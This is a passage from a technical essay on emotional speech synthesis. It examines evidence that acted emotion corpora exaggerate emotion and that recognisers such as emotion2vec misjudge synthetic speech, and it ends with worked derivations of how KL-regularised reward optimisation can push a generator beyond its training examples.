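An acted corpus might sound exaggerated because it contains more strong emotion than other recordings. Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger (2017), in *The Mirror to Our Soul*, tested this on 1,877 single-sentence clips from 23 collections in five languages. Six people rated how emotional each speaker sounded, from 0 to 4. Acted clips averaged 1.58 and spontaneous ones 1.28, a gap of 0.39 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen acted clip will sound more emotional than a randomly chosen spontaneous one about 61% of the time. Both kinds included clips rated as having no emotion and clips rated at or very near the top of the scale.

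The gap between acted corpora and everyday speech is probably wider than this, because Juslin and colleagues drew the acted clips more or less at random but searched some of the spontaneous collections for emotion. Those collections contained hours of unedited talk, and they used existing annotations to find the stretches most likely to be emotional. They attribute the gap to how researchers collect speech. Actors are usually told to portray strong emotions, while much spontaneous speech comes from settings such as group discussions, where people restrain themselves. Researchers could also record mild acted irritation or real rage, though real rage is hard to find.

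They then chose 117 clips so that acted and spontaneous ones were equally intense, and asked 32 students to rate how genuine each emotion sounded, again from 0 to 4. The spontaneous clips still scored higher, 3.45 to 2.66, so listeners notice something about acted speech besides its intensity. It doesn't seem to be overacting, because the students found the most intense clips slightly more genuine than the milder ones.

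Acoustic measurements of 428 clips, matched for emotion and intensity, gave a similar result. Juslin and colleagues looked for features that changed with emotion differently in acted and spontaneous speech. Five of the 13 features did so in the mild clips, and three did in the moderately intense ones. Some of the differences look like exaggeration. Actors playing mild happiness, for example, varied their pitch more than mildly happy people did. Other differences went the opposite way. At moderate intensity, genuinely sad people had a wider range of loudness than actors playing sad, and pitch rose more steeply in genuinely happy voices than in acted ones. The collections had too few clips of very strong emotion for this comparison, though theatrical acting would presumably be most noticeable there.

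Matching the clips is the right approach for a psychologist studying what acting does to a voice. But an emotion recogniser learns from whatever intensities its corpus contains, so the unmatched gap of 0.39 is more relevant to the first premise. That gap supports a modest version of the premise, that acted corpora contain too much strong emotion and too little mild emotion. It gives little support to the idea that actors' anger is more cartoonish than equally strong real anger.

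Juslin and colleagues also had 17 students name the emotion in the spontaneous clips from nine options. On average, 72% of the students chose the most popular answer for the most intense clips, compared with 58% for the moderate clips and 46% for the mild ones. Real emotion is thus easy to recognise when it is strong, so a corpus of easily recognised anger could consist of real, intense anger.

### Laughs, cries and pain

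Research on laughter suggests that acted emotion isn't always exaggerated. *Should we laugh*, a study of laughter in conversation, describes an experiment in which Lavan and colleagues recorded women laughing at something funny and laughing on request. The real laughs were longer, higher and more variable in pitch, but quieter. On most of these features, then, the performed laughs were weaker than the real ones, much like an anticaricature.

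In *The neural basis of authenticity recognition in laughter and crying* (2021), participants rated acted laughs and cries as less authentic, less arousing and less contagious than real ones. *Individual Differences in Laughter Perception Reveal Roles for Mentalizing and Sensorimotor Systems* also reports that real laughs were more contagious. People can tell the two apart, but not very well. *Pupil dilation reflects the authenticity of received nonverbal vocalizations* (2021) reports 66% accuracy, compared with 65 to 72% in earlier experiments.

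Acted laughter may differ from acted speech because people have less control over it. A helpless laugh is largely involuntary, so people who try to produce one deliberately tend to fall short. Speakers have much more control over the melody of a sentence and can easily overdo it. If so, a judge trained on actors' laughter would be calibrated to laughs that are too tame, and acted recordings could exaggerate emotion in speech but understate it in laughter.

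Research on faces has relied on posing even more heavily. *More than just smiling*, which examines the spontaneous expression of 22 positive emotions, notes that the vast majority of earlier work on how people express particular emotions used posed expressions. One result suggests why this could go unnoticed. The *Pain E-motion Faces Database (PEMF)* contains recordings of the same people in pain from a laser, in pain from pressure, and pretending to be in pain. Viewers judged 63% of the posed faces to be real, but only 56% of the laser faces and 57% of the pressure faces. People evidently have an idea of what pain looks like, and a performance can match it better than real pain does. This matters when people choose recordings for a corpus.

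### Stereotypes through selection

A corpus can become stereotyped even if every actor in it is restrained. According to the selection hypothesis, this happens when researchers keep only the portrayals that listeners recognise.

The invented figures used earlier for angry voices show how selecting clips could exaggerate a corpus. Neutral speech has a pitch variability of 30 Hz, and real angry speech averages 50 Hz with a standard deviation of 12 Hz. Suppose actors reproduce this range exactly, including quiet anger. Listeners find the livelier clips easier to recognise, so the researchers keep the livelier half. If the values follow a bell curve, the remaining clips average about 60 Hz, with a standard deviation of 7 Hz. Although no actor exaggerated, the corpus now has a k of about 1.5 and much less variety than real anger.

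The example assumes that the clips people recognise are the ones with more pronounced features. *Acoustic Profiles in Prototypical Vocal Expressions of Emotion* (Johnstone, Banse and Scherer, 1995) provides evidence on this assumption. It reanalyses 224 portrayals of 14 emotions by 12 professional actors, after 12 judges had tried to name the emotion in each. The researchers split the portrayals of each emotion into a well recognised group, which an average of 8.5 judges had named correctly, and a poorly recognised group, which averaged 3.2, and compared the two on 29 acoustic features.

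For happiness, cold anger, boredom, pride and panic, the poorly recognised portrayals mostly had the same pattern of features as the well recognised ones, but in a weaker form. Removing them would raise the average, as in the example. For sadness and despair, the poorly recognised portrayals varied more, so removing them would make the corpus more uniform. For disgust and interest, the two groups had almost nothing in common acoustically. For shame, the actors seem to have used the same voice as for sadness, and the judges often took it for sadness.

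Johnstone and colleagues interpreted the split differently. They thought it arguable that well recognised portrayals are closer to natural emotional speech, in which case selecting them would improve a corpus. The later experiments suggest that this is only partly right. Well recognised portrayals may resemble real emotion at its strongest, since Juslin's listeners largely agreed about intense spontaneous clips. But they are unlikely to resemble most real emotion, so a corpus without hard cases leaves out much of how people sound. Real emotion in the radio interviews was hard for people to recognise, and natural speech is also harder than acted speech for machines, according to *The phonetic bases of vocal expressed emotion* (2019).

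The instructions given to actors are another possible source of exaggeration, which the Geneva corpus (GEMEP) tests. Bänziger and Scherer had ten theatre actors improvise scenes with a director and perform some emotions at three strengths. They assumed that the weaker versions would be closer to daily life and the stronger ones more stereotyped. Viewers' and listeners' ratings rose with the requested strength, from about 2.5 on a four-point scale for the weaker versions to 2.7 for the ordinary ones and 3.1 for the stronger ones. RAVDESS also has portrayals at two strengths, and *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli* (2026) lists the requested strength as one factor that can influence the pitch, loudness and duration of its clips.

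Bänziger and Scherer also expected the stronger versions to be less believable. For one set of six emotions, including hot anger and despair, the requested strength made no significant difference. For another set, including joy and sadness, the ordinary versions scored 6.7 out of 10, while the weaker and stronger ones scored 6.4 and 6.3. Across the 1,260 portrayals the team picked from more than 7,000 recordings, the more intense and more recognisable portrayals were generally more believable. Bänziger and Scherer take this as evidence against the idea that recognisable acting sounds stereotyped and unreal.

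Believability ratings tend to rise with the intensity of a portrayal. This is fair evidence that people don't hear intense acting as fake, and it fits the students' ratings of genuineness in Juslin's experiment. But it doesn't show that the portrayals are like real life, since the raters heard no spontaneous recordings and were judging how well an actor conveyed a natural impression. It also means that checking for believability doesn't guard well against exaggeration. The Geneva team chose portrayals with high believability and satisfactory recognition for a smaller core set. Recognition also tends to rise with intensity, so this choice probably favoured the more intense performances.

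Among the corpora that emotion judges learn from, RAVDESS and TESS are the most exposed to the selection effect, because their makers filtered the takes for clarity. The improvised half of IEMOCAP is closer to the radio re-enactments. Avoiding actors doesn't remove the problem. If the recognisers used to pick MSP-Podcast's clips for rating failed to detect quiet anger, they would have left it out of the corpus, just as a human editor would.

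The most direct test would compare the takes a team kept with those it discarded, for the same actors and sentences. The 1995 reanalysis comes close, but even its poorly recognised portrayals had passed a first selection for clarity, so the faintest performances were never measured.

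## What emotion recognisers learn from their recordings

The second premise is that judges learn the exaggeration in their examples and score exaggerated instances above ordinary ones. In early evidence for this, *Patterns, Prototypes, Performance* (Seppi, Batliner and colleagues, 2008) measured how much better a classifier does on clearer emotional speech. The researchers used recordings of 51 German children talking to a robot dog, which a hidden operator put through a fixed series of actions to provoke reactions. Five linguistics students labelled each word. The researchers divided the speech into 4,543 short chunks in four classes: angry, neutral, emphatic and "motherese", the tone people use with babies. The larger the share of the students' labels that supported a chunk's class, the more prototypical the researchers considered the chunk.

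The classifier scored 63.0 out of 100 on all the chunks and 80.4 on those with at least 75% agreement, using a measure that combines overall accuracy with the average accuracy per class. Nobody had asked the children to act, so speech can be prototypical without being performed.

Seppi and his co-authors also trained the classifier on the clearer chunks and tested it on everything. Leaving out chunks with less than 60% agreement raised the score slightly, to 65.0. Stricter selection lowered it, and a classifier trained only on chunks with full agreement scored 48.9, although it had just 430 chunks to learn from. A judge trained on recordings filtered for clarity, as RAVDESS and TESS were, may therefore miss a good deal of ordinary emotion, which is a weaker claim than the second premise.

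In *Annotators' agreement and spontaneous emotion classification performance* (2015), Vlasenko and Wendemuth trained a classifier on acted speech and tested it on spontaneous speech. The training data was EMO-DB, in which ten professional actors speak ten German sentences, and the test data was VAM, which contains 947 utterances by guests on a German talk show. The classifier only had to distinguish high arousal (excited speech) from low arousal (calm speech). It averaged 71.9% on all of VAM and 98.6% on the clips that annotators had most often placed at one end of the arousal scale. They concluded that the most intense spontaneous speech is comparable with acted speech.

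There were only 37 of these clips, 35 excited and two calm, and the 98.6% reflects a single mistake. A classifier trained on talk-show guests would probably also have done well on them, since very calm and very excited voices are easy to tell apart. The result fits the idea that training on acted speech helps a classifier recognise intense emotion, but the test included no comparison that could separate the effect of using actors from the ease of the task.

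Kumawat and Routray, in *Improving speech emotion recognition with data expression aware multi-task learning* (2023), compared the two kinds of speech in IEMOCAP, where the same performers recorded rehearsed plays and improvised scenes. They trained one recogniser on each kind and a third on both, all to distinguish four emotions, then tested them on a pair of performers whose speech was not in the training data.

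| Training speech | Accuracy on scripted speech | Accuracy on improvised speech |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| Improvised | 47.7% | 58.9% |
| Both | 50.6% | 54.7% |

Recognisers scored about eight points lower when the training and test speech differed in style, whether they were trained on scripted or improvised speech, so scripted speech isn't uniquely bad training data. Each recogniser did best on the style it was trained on. Some of the gap may come from the different mixtures of emotions in the two kinds of speech rather than from delivery. Anger makes up 27% of the scripted test clips but only 4% of the improvised ones, and a recogniser gains accuracy just by predicting anger about as often as it occurs.

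### Faces, with people for comparison

A machine's preference for clear examples means little if people share it. In *Emotion recognition from posed and spontaneous dynamic expressions*, Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues showed human observers and a machine classifier the same videos of six basic emotions, taken from many databases. Both were generally more accurate on posed faces. But the machine was more accurate than people on posed faces that had the prototypical pattern for their emotion, and only matched them on spontaneous faces. Krumhuber and her co-authors infer that automated systems rely on how prototypical an expression is.

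Whether a machine recognises emotions better than people do depends on the machine. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers for facial affect* reports an accuracy of 72% for people and between 48% and 62% for the eight products. The two best products came close to people on posed faces, but most of the eight did worse on spontaneous faces than on posed ones. The strength of the expressions probably explains much of this gap. In *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, observers judged posed faces to be more intense and less natural than spontaneous ones, and recognised an emotion better the more intense it was. The machine tested in that study mostly confused the same emotions that people did.

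Kim, Küster and colleagues (2023), in *Human and machine recognition of dynamic and static facial expressions*, also report that the intended emotion was at least as easy to recognise from a still image of its peak as from the whole video. A single typical moment can be enough for the right label, so a judge that only assigns labels gains little from assessing the rest of the performance.

### How accurate recognisers are on natural speech

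*The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) describes the best recent test on speech from people who aren't acting. The challenge attracted 93 research teams, which trained their recognisers on MSP-Podcast. The hidden test set had 3,200 clips. *MATER* (2025), one of the entries, reports that they were divided equally among eight emotions, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

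The competition ranked entries by macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1. For each emotion, the score combines the share of clips with that emotion that the recogniser found and the share of clips it gave that label that were labelled correctly. It averages these over all eight emotions, so a recogniser can't do well by calling everything neutral. Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) entered a single system that scored just above 0.4, better than 95% of the submissions.

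Even this figure leaves out the hardest speech. Another entry, *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025), explains that the test set excludes clips on which the annotators couldn't settle on one emotion. The most successful entries combined a model of the sound with a model of the words. Such a recogniser may label a sentence about a funeral as sad because of its words, however it is spoken. This is useful in a call centre but almost no help in judging how a synthetic voice delivers a given sentence.

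### How emotion2vec is built

Developers who need a judge for speech often use emotion2vec, an open-source model, instead of training their own. Its makers trained it in two stages, the first using 262 hours of emotional speech without emotion labels. They started from data2vec, a general speech model, and trained a "student" copy on recordings with stretches blanked out to predict the internal values that a "teacher" copy computed from the complete recordings. The resulting model produces an embedding of each clip. Nothing in this stage identifies which features of the sound are emotional, so the embedding also contains information about the speaker's voice and the words.

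In the second stage, a small classifier learns from labelled recordings to predict an emotion from the embedding. The best-known ready-made versions, called *emotion2vec+*, each choose between seven emotions (including neutral), "other" and "unknown". The smallest was trained on 201 hours of academic recordings from *EmoBox* (2024), a benchmark of 32 emotion datasets in 14 languages. The next was trained on 4,788 hours and the largest on 42,526 hours. An earlier version of the model, rather than people, labelled nearly all of this speech. The developers then filtered the results, keeping about a quarter of 160,000 hours for the largest model.

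The developers have said they will describe the filter later. A common method is to keep the clips that the earlier model labelled with the highest confidence. If they used this method, the selection effect described for acted corpora would apply here too. The earlier model would have learned partly from actors and then selected the natural recordings most similar to what it already recognised, so the 42,526-hour corpus could be less varied than its size suggests.

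### The same emotion in a synthetic voice

Most emotion recognisers learned only from human voices, but to judge generated speech they have to work on synthetic voices too. In March 2026, Ge, Zhao and colleagues tested whether they do in *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*. They had GPT-4o write 3,028 sentences and two speech generators say them with a requested emotion. The recogniser Emotion2vec mostly got the emotion wrong. Because the generators might have failed to express it, four annotators removed every clip in which the intended emotion wasn't clear, but Emotion2vec still did badly on the remaining clips.

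The sentences might also have been unlike anything in its training data, so the researchers went back to standard corpora. They transcribed human recordings from TESS and IEMOCAP, had generators speak the transcripts with emotion, and again removed the unclear clips. They then trained one version of emotion2vec's classifier on human recordings from TESS, IEMOCAP and RAVDESS, and another on the synthetic recordings.

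| Training speech | Human TESS | Synthetic TESS | Human IEMOCAP | Synthetic IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.6% | 15.3% | 71.3% | 49.6% |
| Synthetic | 15.0% | 91.8% | 55.7% | 89.2% |

TESS has seven emotions, so 15% is about what guessing would achieve. The version trained on human speech identified about half of the angry and fearful synthetic clips and almost none of the others. It scored 99.6% on human recordings, but TESS contains only two actresses, and a classifier can reach that score by learning how those two perform each emotion. On IEMOCAP, which has ten speakers and ordinary dialogue, the classifier did worse on human speech, but its accuracy dropped much less on synthetic speech.

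Ge and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that each predict one property of a clip from its embedding. A probe distinguished synthetic speech from human speech with 99.8% accuracy, but identified the emotion with only 59.9% accuracy. They take this to suggest that the embedding reflects how a clip was made more than the emotion in it. The comparison overstates the difference, because random guessing would be right half the time on the first task and much less often on the second. Still, a classifier built on this embedding can easily tell the two kinds of speech apart, and may base its decisions on features associated with one of them.

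A further experiment traced the problem to the language model in CosyVoice 2, one of the generators. This model turns the text into a sequence of speech codes. A second model turns the codes into a spectrogram, a map of the sound's energy at each frequency over time, and a third turns the spectrogram into audio. Emotion2vec was right on 83.9% of the human TESS recordings in this test, and on 84.1% after the researchers converted them into codes and back into audio, so the conversion did not reduce accuracy. When the language model wrote the codes from text, accuracy fell to about 30%. With the original recording as a reference for the voice, it was still only 35%, or about 50% after annotators removed the unclear clips.

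Ge and her co-authors blame a mismatch between the codes that the generator predicts and those of human speech. Another possible explanation is that the generator expressed sadness in a way that people accept but that differs from the two actresses' way, since the codes probably carry much of the delivery, such as timing and melody. If so, the recogniser learned one narrow style of performance, which is closer to the second premise than a reaction to synthetic sound would be. It is hard to decide between the two explanations because the annotators, graduate students from the same research group, knew which emotion to listen for, and people hear sadness in a clip more easily when told to expect it.

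More varied training helped only in part. Trained on both human and synthetic clips, the classifier averaged 89% accuracy on new synthetic clips from the same sources, but 33% on synthetic versions of CREMA-D sentences, even though its training data included the human CREMA-D recordings and other clips from the same generators. The researchers then penalised the classifier for using any feature that revealed where a clip came from, which raised the 33% to between 41% and 51%, depending on the variant. Accuracy on generators that were not in the training data was about 49%, and the penalty did not usefully change it.

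Large models that accept audio directly have a different weakness, in that they seem to judge emotion more from the words than from the voice. Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o Audio averaged 73% on two datasets in which the words usually reveal the emotion, but about 20% on TESS and CREMA-D, where speakers say the same sentences in every emotion. Instructions to attend to the voice made no difference. Not every judge becomes less accurate on synthetic speech. C2SER, another open-source recogniser, and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did poorly on TESS, but synthetic speech was not the cause. C2SER was right on 48% of the human clips and 55% of the synthetic ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 22% and 27%.

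### Measuring similarity instead

Some developers skip the labels and compare the generated clip's embedding with that of a human recording that has the desired emotion. They usually measure closeness with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In *The False Resonance* (April 2026), Tsai, Lin and colleagues tested this practice on sets of three human recordings: a reference, a clip with the same emotion and a clip with a different one. A good measure should place the matching clip closer to the reference, and guessing would be right half the time.

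In the hardest version, all three clips came from one speaker, but only the clip with the wrong emotion repeated the reference's sentence. If the reference is a woman saying angrily that she has missed her bus, the right clip is the same woman saying something else angrily, and the wrong one is her saying cheerfully that she has missed her bus. The original emotion2vec placed the right clip closer to the reference only 3.4% of the time on CREMA-D and 20% on MSP-IMPROV, a corpus of acted conversations. When all three clips had the same speaker and the same words, so that only the emotion could differ, it reached 63% on CREMA-D and 50% on MSP-IMPROV. The fine-tuned emotion2vec+ models did better with repeated words, but still scored only 50% to 53% on MSP-IMPROV. The researchers didn't test these models on CREMA-D because the models' training data included it.

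Tsai and colleagues also tested arousal and valence (how positive or negative a voice sounds), which listeners had rated from 1 to 5. In the arousal test, the reference and the two clips compared with it had the same emotion and valence. One clip matched the reference's arousal exactly and the other differed by at least a point, as a furious voice might differ from an annoyed one. The original emotion2vec picked the matching clip 53% to 55% of the time. The emotion2vec+ models did so 53% to 57% of the time, and up to 62% for valence. This matters more than the 3.4% for a premise about exaggeration, because a measure that barely distinguishes fury from annoyance would push a generator only weakly toward either.

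These failures show a flaw in the similarity measure, but not necessarily in the labels. A classifier can learn to ignore the parts of an embedding that carry words and voices, whereas cosine similarity uses the whole embedding. Developers still rely on the measure, though it often disagrees with people. Five researchers listened to pairs of generated clips and chose the clip in each pair whose emotion was closer to a reference. In 400 comparisons where at least four researchers agreed, the emotion2vec+ models matched the majority's choice 52% to 65% of the time.

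*Toward Human-Aligned Judgement of Speech Emotion Similarity* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, September 2026) introduced SES-Judge as a replacement for cosine similarity. SES-Judge scores how similar any two clips are in emotion, and was trained on part of SES-Bench, a collection of 3,822 comparisons. In each comparison, five people heard a reference clip and two generated clips, and said which generated clip was closer to the reference in emotion and by how much. The training references are podcast speech, and the test references are acted clips from CREMA-D. On test comparisons with a clear winner, SES-Judge agreed with people 75% of the time, against 66% for emotion2vec and 61% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its scores correlated with the size of people's preferences at 0.53, compared with 0.31 for emotion2vec.

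Ordinary emotion labels could not replace the human comparisons. The best classifier the team trained on the podcast corpus and the same synthetic clips agreed with people 67% of the time. Models that had learned to predict degrees of arousal, valence and dominance (how much in control a speaker sounds) did better, at up to 72%. Degrees seem to preserve details about similarity that are lost when a model must choose between labels like "angry" and "sad".

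Judges trained on ratings of synthetic speech can also become fairly accurate without a reference. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an emotional speech task in which eight teams predicted how well listeners would say a generated clip matched its intended emotion. The teams had 12,746 rated clips for training. The best system's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.785 with the listeners' ratings, where 1 would mean the same order. Most teams beat a version of Gemini that was given the same instructions as the listeners. Arousal was the easiest emotional quality to predict, so a judge trained for the purpose can measure it, even though emotion2vec's similarity score mostly misses it.

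However, a judge could predict the listeners' ratings perfectly and still score a caricature above an ordinary angry person. The listeners rated how well a clip matched the label "angry", and a shout may match that label better than quiet anger does. SES-Bench is less likely to reward exaggeration because it compares clips with a reference, so a clip that is much angrier than the reference should lose to one that is equally angry. But if the reference is overacted, the comparison would still favour overacted clips.

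### Which faults lead to caricature

The three types of error in a judge that matter here are a bias towards prototypes, insensitivity to intensity, and reliance on shortcuts. They can push a generator in quite different directions.

The invented pitch figures from earlier (30 Hz for neutral speech, 50 Hz for real anger and 60 Hz for actors' anger) show how a bias towards prototypes could arise. Suppose each kind of speech has a standard deviation of 12 Hz and follows a bell curve. A recogniser hears equal numbers of neutral and angry clips and learns the probability that a clip is angry from its pitch variability alone. For an ideal recogniser, that probability is

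$$P(\text{angry} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\frac{m - 30}{144}\left(x - \frac{m + 30}{2}\right)}}$$

where x is the clip's pitch variability, m is the average of the angry training clips and 144 is the square of 12.

| Clip | Score after training on real anger | Score after training on actors' anger |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet anger, 40 Hz | 50% | 26% |
| Average real anger, 50 Hz | 80% | 74% |
| Average actors' anger, 60 Hz | 94% | 96% |
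| More extreme than either, 75 Hz | 99.2% | 99.8% |

Both recognisers give their highest score to the most extreme voice. The score measures how confidently a clip can be distinguished from neutral speech, not how typical it is of anger, so it keeps rising past the average of the training examples. Training on the actors' recordings mainly lowers the score for quiet anger, from an even chance to about one in four. If real recognisers behave like this, the second premise is partly right for the wrong reason, since a recogniser can score exaggerated speech highest even when its training recordings contain none. Of the three faults, only this one directly predicts caricature. The experiments on prototypical speech and posed faces are compatible with it, but they measured how often labels were correct, not whether the score kept rising as the emotion grew stronger.

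A judge that can't detect intensity would give all four clips in the table the same score. It can't reward a generator for becoming more theatrical or correct one that already is. If a generator has learned overly strong anger by imitating acted recordings, it will tend to keep it. Cosine similarity between emotion2vec embeddings is almost this insensitive when the clips share an emotion. A reward based only on the label, like the 5 points in EMORL-TTS, has a milder version of the problem, because once a clip is safely across the classification boundary, more intensity doesn't raise its reward.

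If a judge takes the shortcut of scoring the words, it has little influence on the voice, because every version of a sentence has the same words and gets much the same score. A shortcut based on sounds peculiar to certain recordings is more dangerous, because a generator can learn to produce them. This would usually be artefact exploitation. It could lead to caricature only if the shortcut happened to be a feature of real angry speech too, such as loudness.

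There is considerably better evidence that emotion2vec relies on shortcuts and is insensitive to emotional strength than that it scores exaggerated speech higher. This last possibility would be easy to test directly. RAVDESS has the same actors saying the same sentences at two strengths, and software could stretch the pitch and loudness of a spontaneous angry clip in small steps, from a k of 0.5 to a k of 2. The second premise would hold for emotion2vec if its anger score kept rising after listeners began to hear overacting, and would fail if the score peaked near a k of 1.

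## When optimisation overshoots the examples

The third premise is that optimisation carries a judge's exaggeration into the policy, which ends up as exaggerated as the examples or more so. Mathematics can answer part of this before anyone trains a generator, because the RLHF objective (average reward minus a KL penalty) has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

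Each output's probability under the reference model is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible outputs, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training with preference pairs but no separate reward model, includes the derivation. For a single prompt, the objective is the policy's average of the reward minus β times the logarithm of π/π_ref. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

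$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z$$

The policy does not affect the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the policy equals π*.

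Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If one version of a sentence scores one point higher than another, the best policy multiplies its relative probability by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Real training usually stops well short of this solution, and a generator can't learn from voices it never produces, but the formula still shows the direction in which a given reward pushes.

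### One feature, four rewards

This example again uses pitch variability to represent the whole voice. The figures are invented, but two of them are close to what Jürgens and colleagues measured in radio interviews (23 Hz) and actors' versions of them (31 Hz). Suppose that before optimisation the generator's pitch variability averages 23 Hz, with a standard deviation of 5 Hz. Its judge learned from equal numbers of neutral clips, averaging 20 Hz, and actors' emotional clips, averaging 31 Hz, both with a standard deviation of 6 Hz. Pitch variability follows a bell curve in all three groups.

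One possible reward is the judge's log-odds, the logarithm of how many times likelier a clip is to be emotional than neutral. For a clip with a pitch variability of x, this is

$$r(x) = \frac{31-20}{36}\,(x - 25.5) \approx 0.306\,(x-25.5)$$

where 36 is the square of 6. Every extra hertz earns another 0.306 points, whether the voice is at 25 Hz or 60 Hz. Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential of this kind moves it along without changing its width, and the new average is

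$$23 + \frac{25 \times 0.306}{\beta} \approx 23 + \frac{7.64}{\beta}$$

where 25 is the square of the generator's standard deviation. The average rises to 30.6 Hz when β is 1 and to 38.3 Hz when β is 0.5, well past the actors. With neutral speech as the norm and the actors as the real instances, 38.3 Hz is a k of about 1.7.

Another possible reward is the log-density of the emotional class, which measures how common a clip's pitch variability is among the actors' emotional clips. It is highest at 31 Hz and falls on both sides. The best policy's average is then a compromise between 23 and 31 Hz:

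$$\frac{23/25 + 31/(36\beta)}{1/25 + 1/(36\beta)}$$

This gives an average of 26.3 Hz when β is 1 and 27.7 Hz when β is 0.5. As β gets smaller, the spread keeps shrinking, but the average never passes 31 Hz.

The table adds two more rewards. One is the probability that the clip is emotional, and the other is a label-only reward that gives 6 points more to any clip the judge labels emotional, as in EMORL-TTS. Each cell shows the best policy's average, with its standard deviation in brackets, both in hertz.

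| Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 30.6 (5.0) | 38.3 (5.0) | 99.4 (5.0) |
| Log-density of the emotional class | 26.3 (3.8) | 27.7 (3.2) | 30.0 (1.8) |
| Probability of the emotional class | 24.3 (5.1) | 25.7 (5.0) | 32.0 (3.2) |
| Label only | 28.7 (2.7) | 28.7 (2.6) | 28.7 (2.6) |

The same judge, trained on the same recordings, can therefore produce a caricature or a loss of variety, depending on which of its outputs is used as the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) helps explain the difference. It treats the reference model as a prior belief about what to say and the reward as the logarithm of how well each output fits some new evidence. With the log-density reward and a β of 1, the policy combines two bell curves, one for the generator and one for the actors, and ends up between them and narrower than either.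 The log-odds reward also subtracts the log-density of neutral speech, so the policy gains from sounding unlike neutral speech. Past 31 Hz, this gain is always larger than the loss from sounding less like the actors.

When the reward is the class probability, each extra hertz adds less reward as the probability nears 1. The policy moves only a little when β is 1, partly because the reward ranges only from 0 to 1. It moves slightly past the actors when β is 0.1 and reaches 38.7 Hz when β is 0.01. By contrast, a label-only reward, like the one for emotion in EMORL-TTS, could not push the average past 28.7 Hz in this example. The best policy under that reward almost stops producing voices below 25.5 Hz, where the judge's label changes, and keeps the remaining voices in the same proportions as before.

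Written answers are more exposed to overshooting because differences between a Bradley–Terry reward model's scores are log-odds, which have no upper limit. If the score rises steadily with some feature of the answers, the first row of the table applies.

The first row also shows that overshooting doesn't require exaggerated examples. Suppose the judge had learned from ordinary emotional speech averaging 26 Hz instead of from actors. Each extra hertz would then add 0.167 points to the reward, and the policy would average 27.2 Hz when β is 1 and 31.3 Hz when β is 0.5. At the lower β, the generator would be as lively as the actors even if no actors had been recorded. A judge trained on actors would bring the generator to that level with less optimisation because its reward is steeper.

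How far the generator moves also depends on how much its output already varies. If its standard deviation were 2.5 Hz instead of 5, the generator would move only a quarter as far, to 24.9 Hz when β is 1. We should therefore expect training to cause the most exaggeration in features that a judge relies on and that the generator already varies a lot.

The straight line in the first row depends on the two classes having equal spread. If the actors' clips had a standard deviation of 5 Hz instead of 6, the log-odds would peak at 56 Hz and then fall. That peak is still far beyond the actors' average, but the overshoot would have a limit. Real recognisers use many features, and their scores for voices unlike any in their training data are hard to predict.

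### Peak shift in pigeons and people

Animals trained to tell two things apart also respond most strongly to something beyond the training examples, an effect psychologists call peak shift. In the late 1950s Hanson rewarded pigeons for responding to 550-nanometre light but not to 560-nanometre light. According to Livesey and McLaren's *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension* (2009), the birds then strongly preferred 540-nanometre light to the 550-nanometre light that had earned them food.

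Spence proposed the usual explanation in 1937. Reward creates a tendency to respond that spreads to similar colours, and the absence of reward creates an inhibition that also spreads. Subtracting the inhibition from the tendency to respond moves the strongest response away from the unrewarded colour. Similarly, subtracting the bell curve for neutral speech from the one for emotional speech gives a peak at about 32.5 Hz, a little above the actors' 31 Hz.

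The pigeons' responses had fallen sharply by the time the light reached 530 nanometres, though, because it was becoming too unfamiliar. A log-odds reward is the difference between the logarithms of the two curves, and in the worked example it never falls.

People sometimes show the same peak as the pigeons, but in most experiments with simple scales such as brightness or pitch, their accuracy kept rising all the way to the most extreme examples. Livesey and McLaren taught 32 people to sort two very similar greens, then tested them on 15 hues from greenish yellow to greenish blue. At first, accuracy peaked a few steps beyond the trained colours, but later in the test it kept rising towards the ends of the range. A second experiment linked the early peak to an inability to describe the difference between the two greens. Livesey and McLaren suggest that people began by judging similarity and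 switched to a rule, such as pressing the left key for yellower greens. A log-odds reward works like such a rule because it also keeps rising towards the extremes.

The comparison with peak shift applies only to the reward model. Hanson's pigeons chose among colours that the experimenter showed them, so their preference for 540 nanometres did not affect what they saw next. A generator in training produces more of whatever scored well, and the reward model then scores these new, more extreme outputs.

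### From a slight preference to near certainty

Optimisation can also exaggerate how often something occurs. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider two answers to one prompt, where a share p of people prefer the first. A Bradley–Terry model that fits these choices exactly gives the two answers a reward difference of log(p/(1−p)). If the reference model produces both equally often, the best policy gives the first answer with probability

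$$\frac{p^{1/\beta}}{p^{1/\beta} + (1-p)^{1/\beta}}$$

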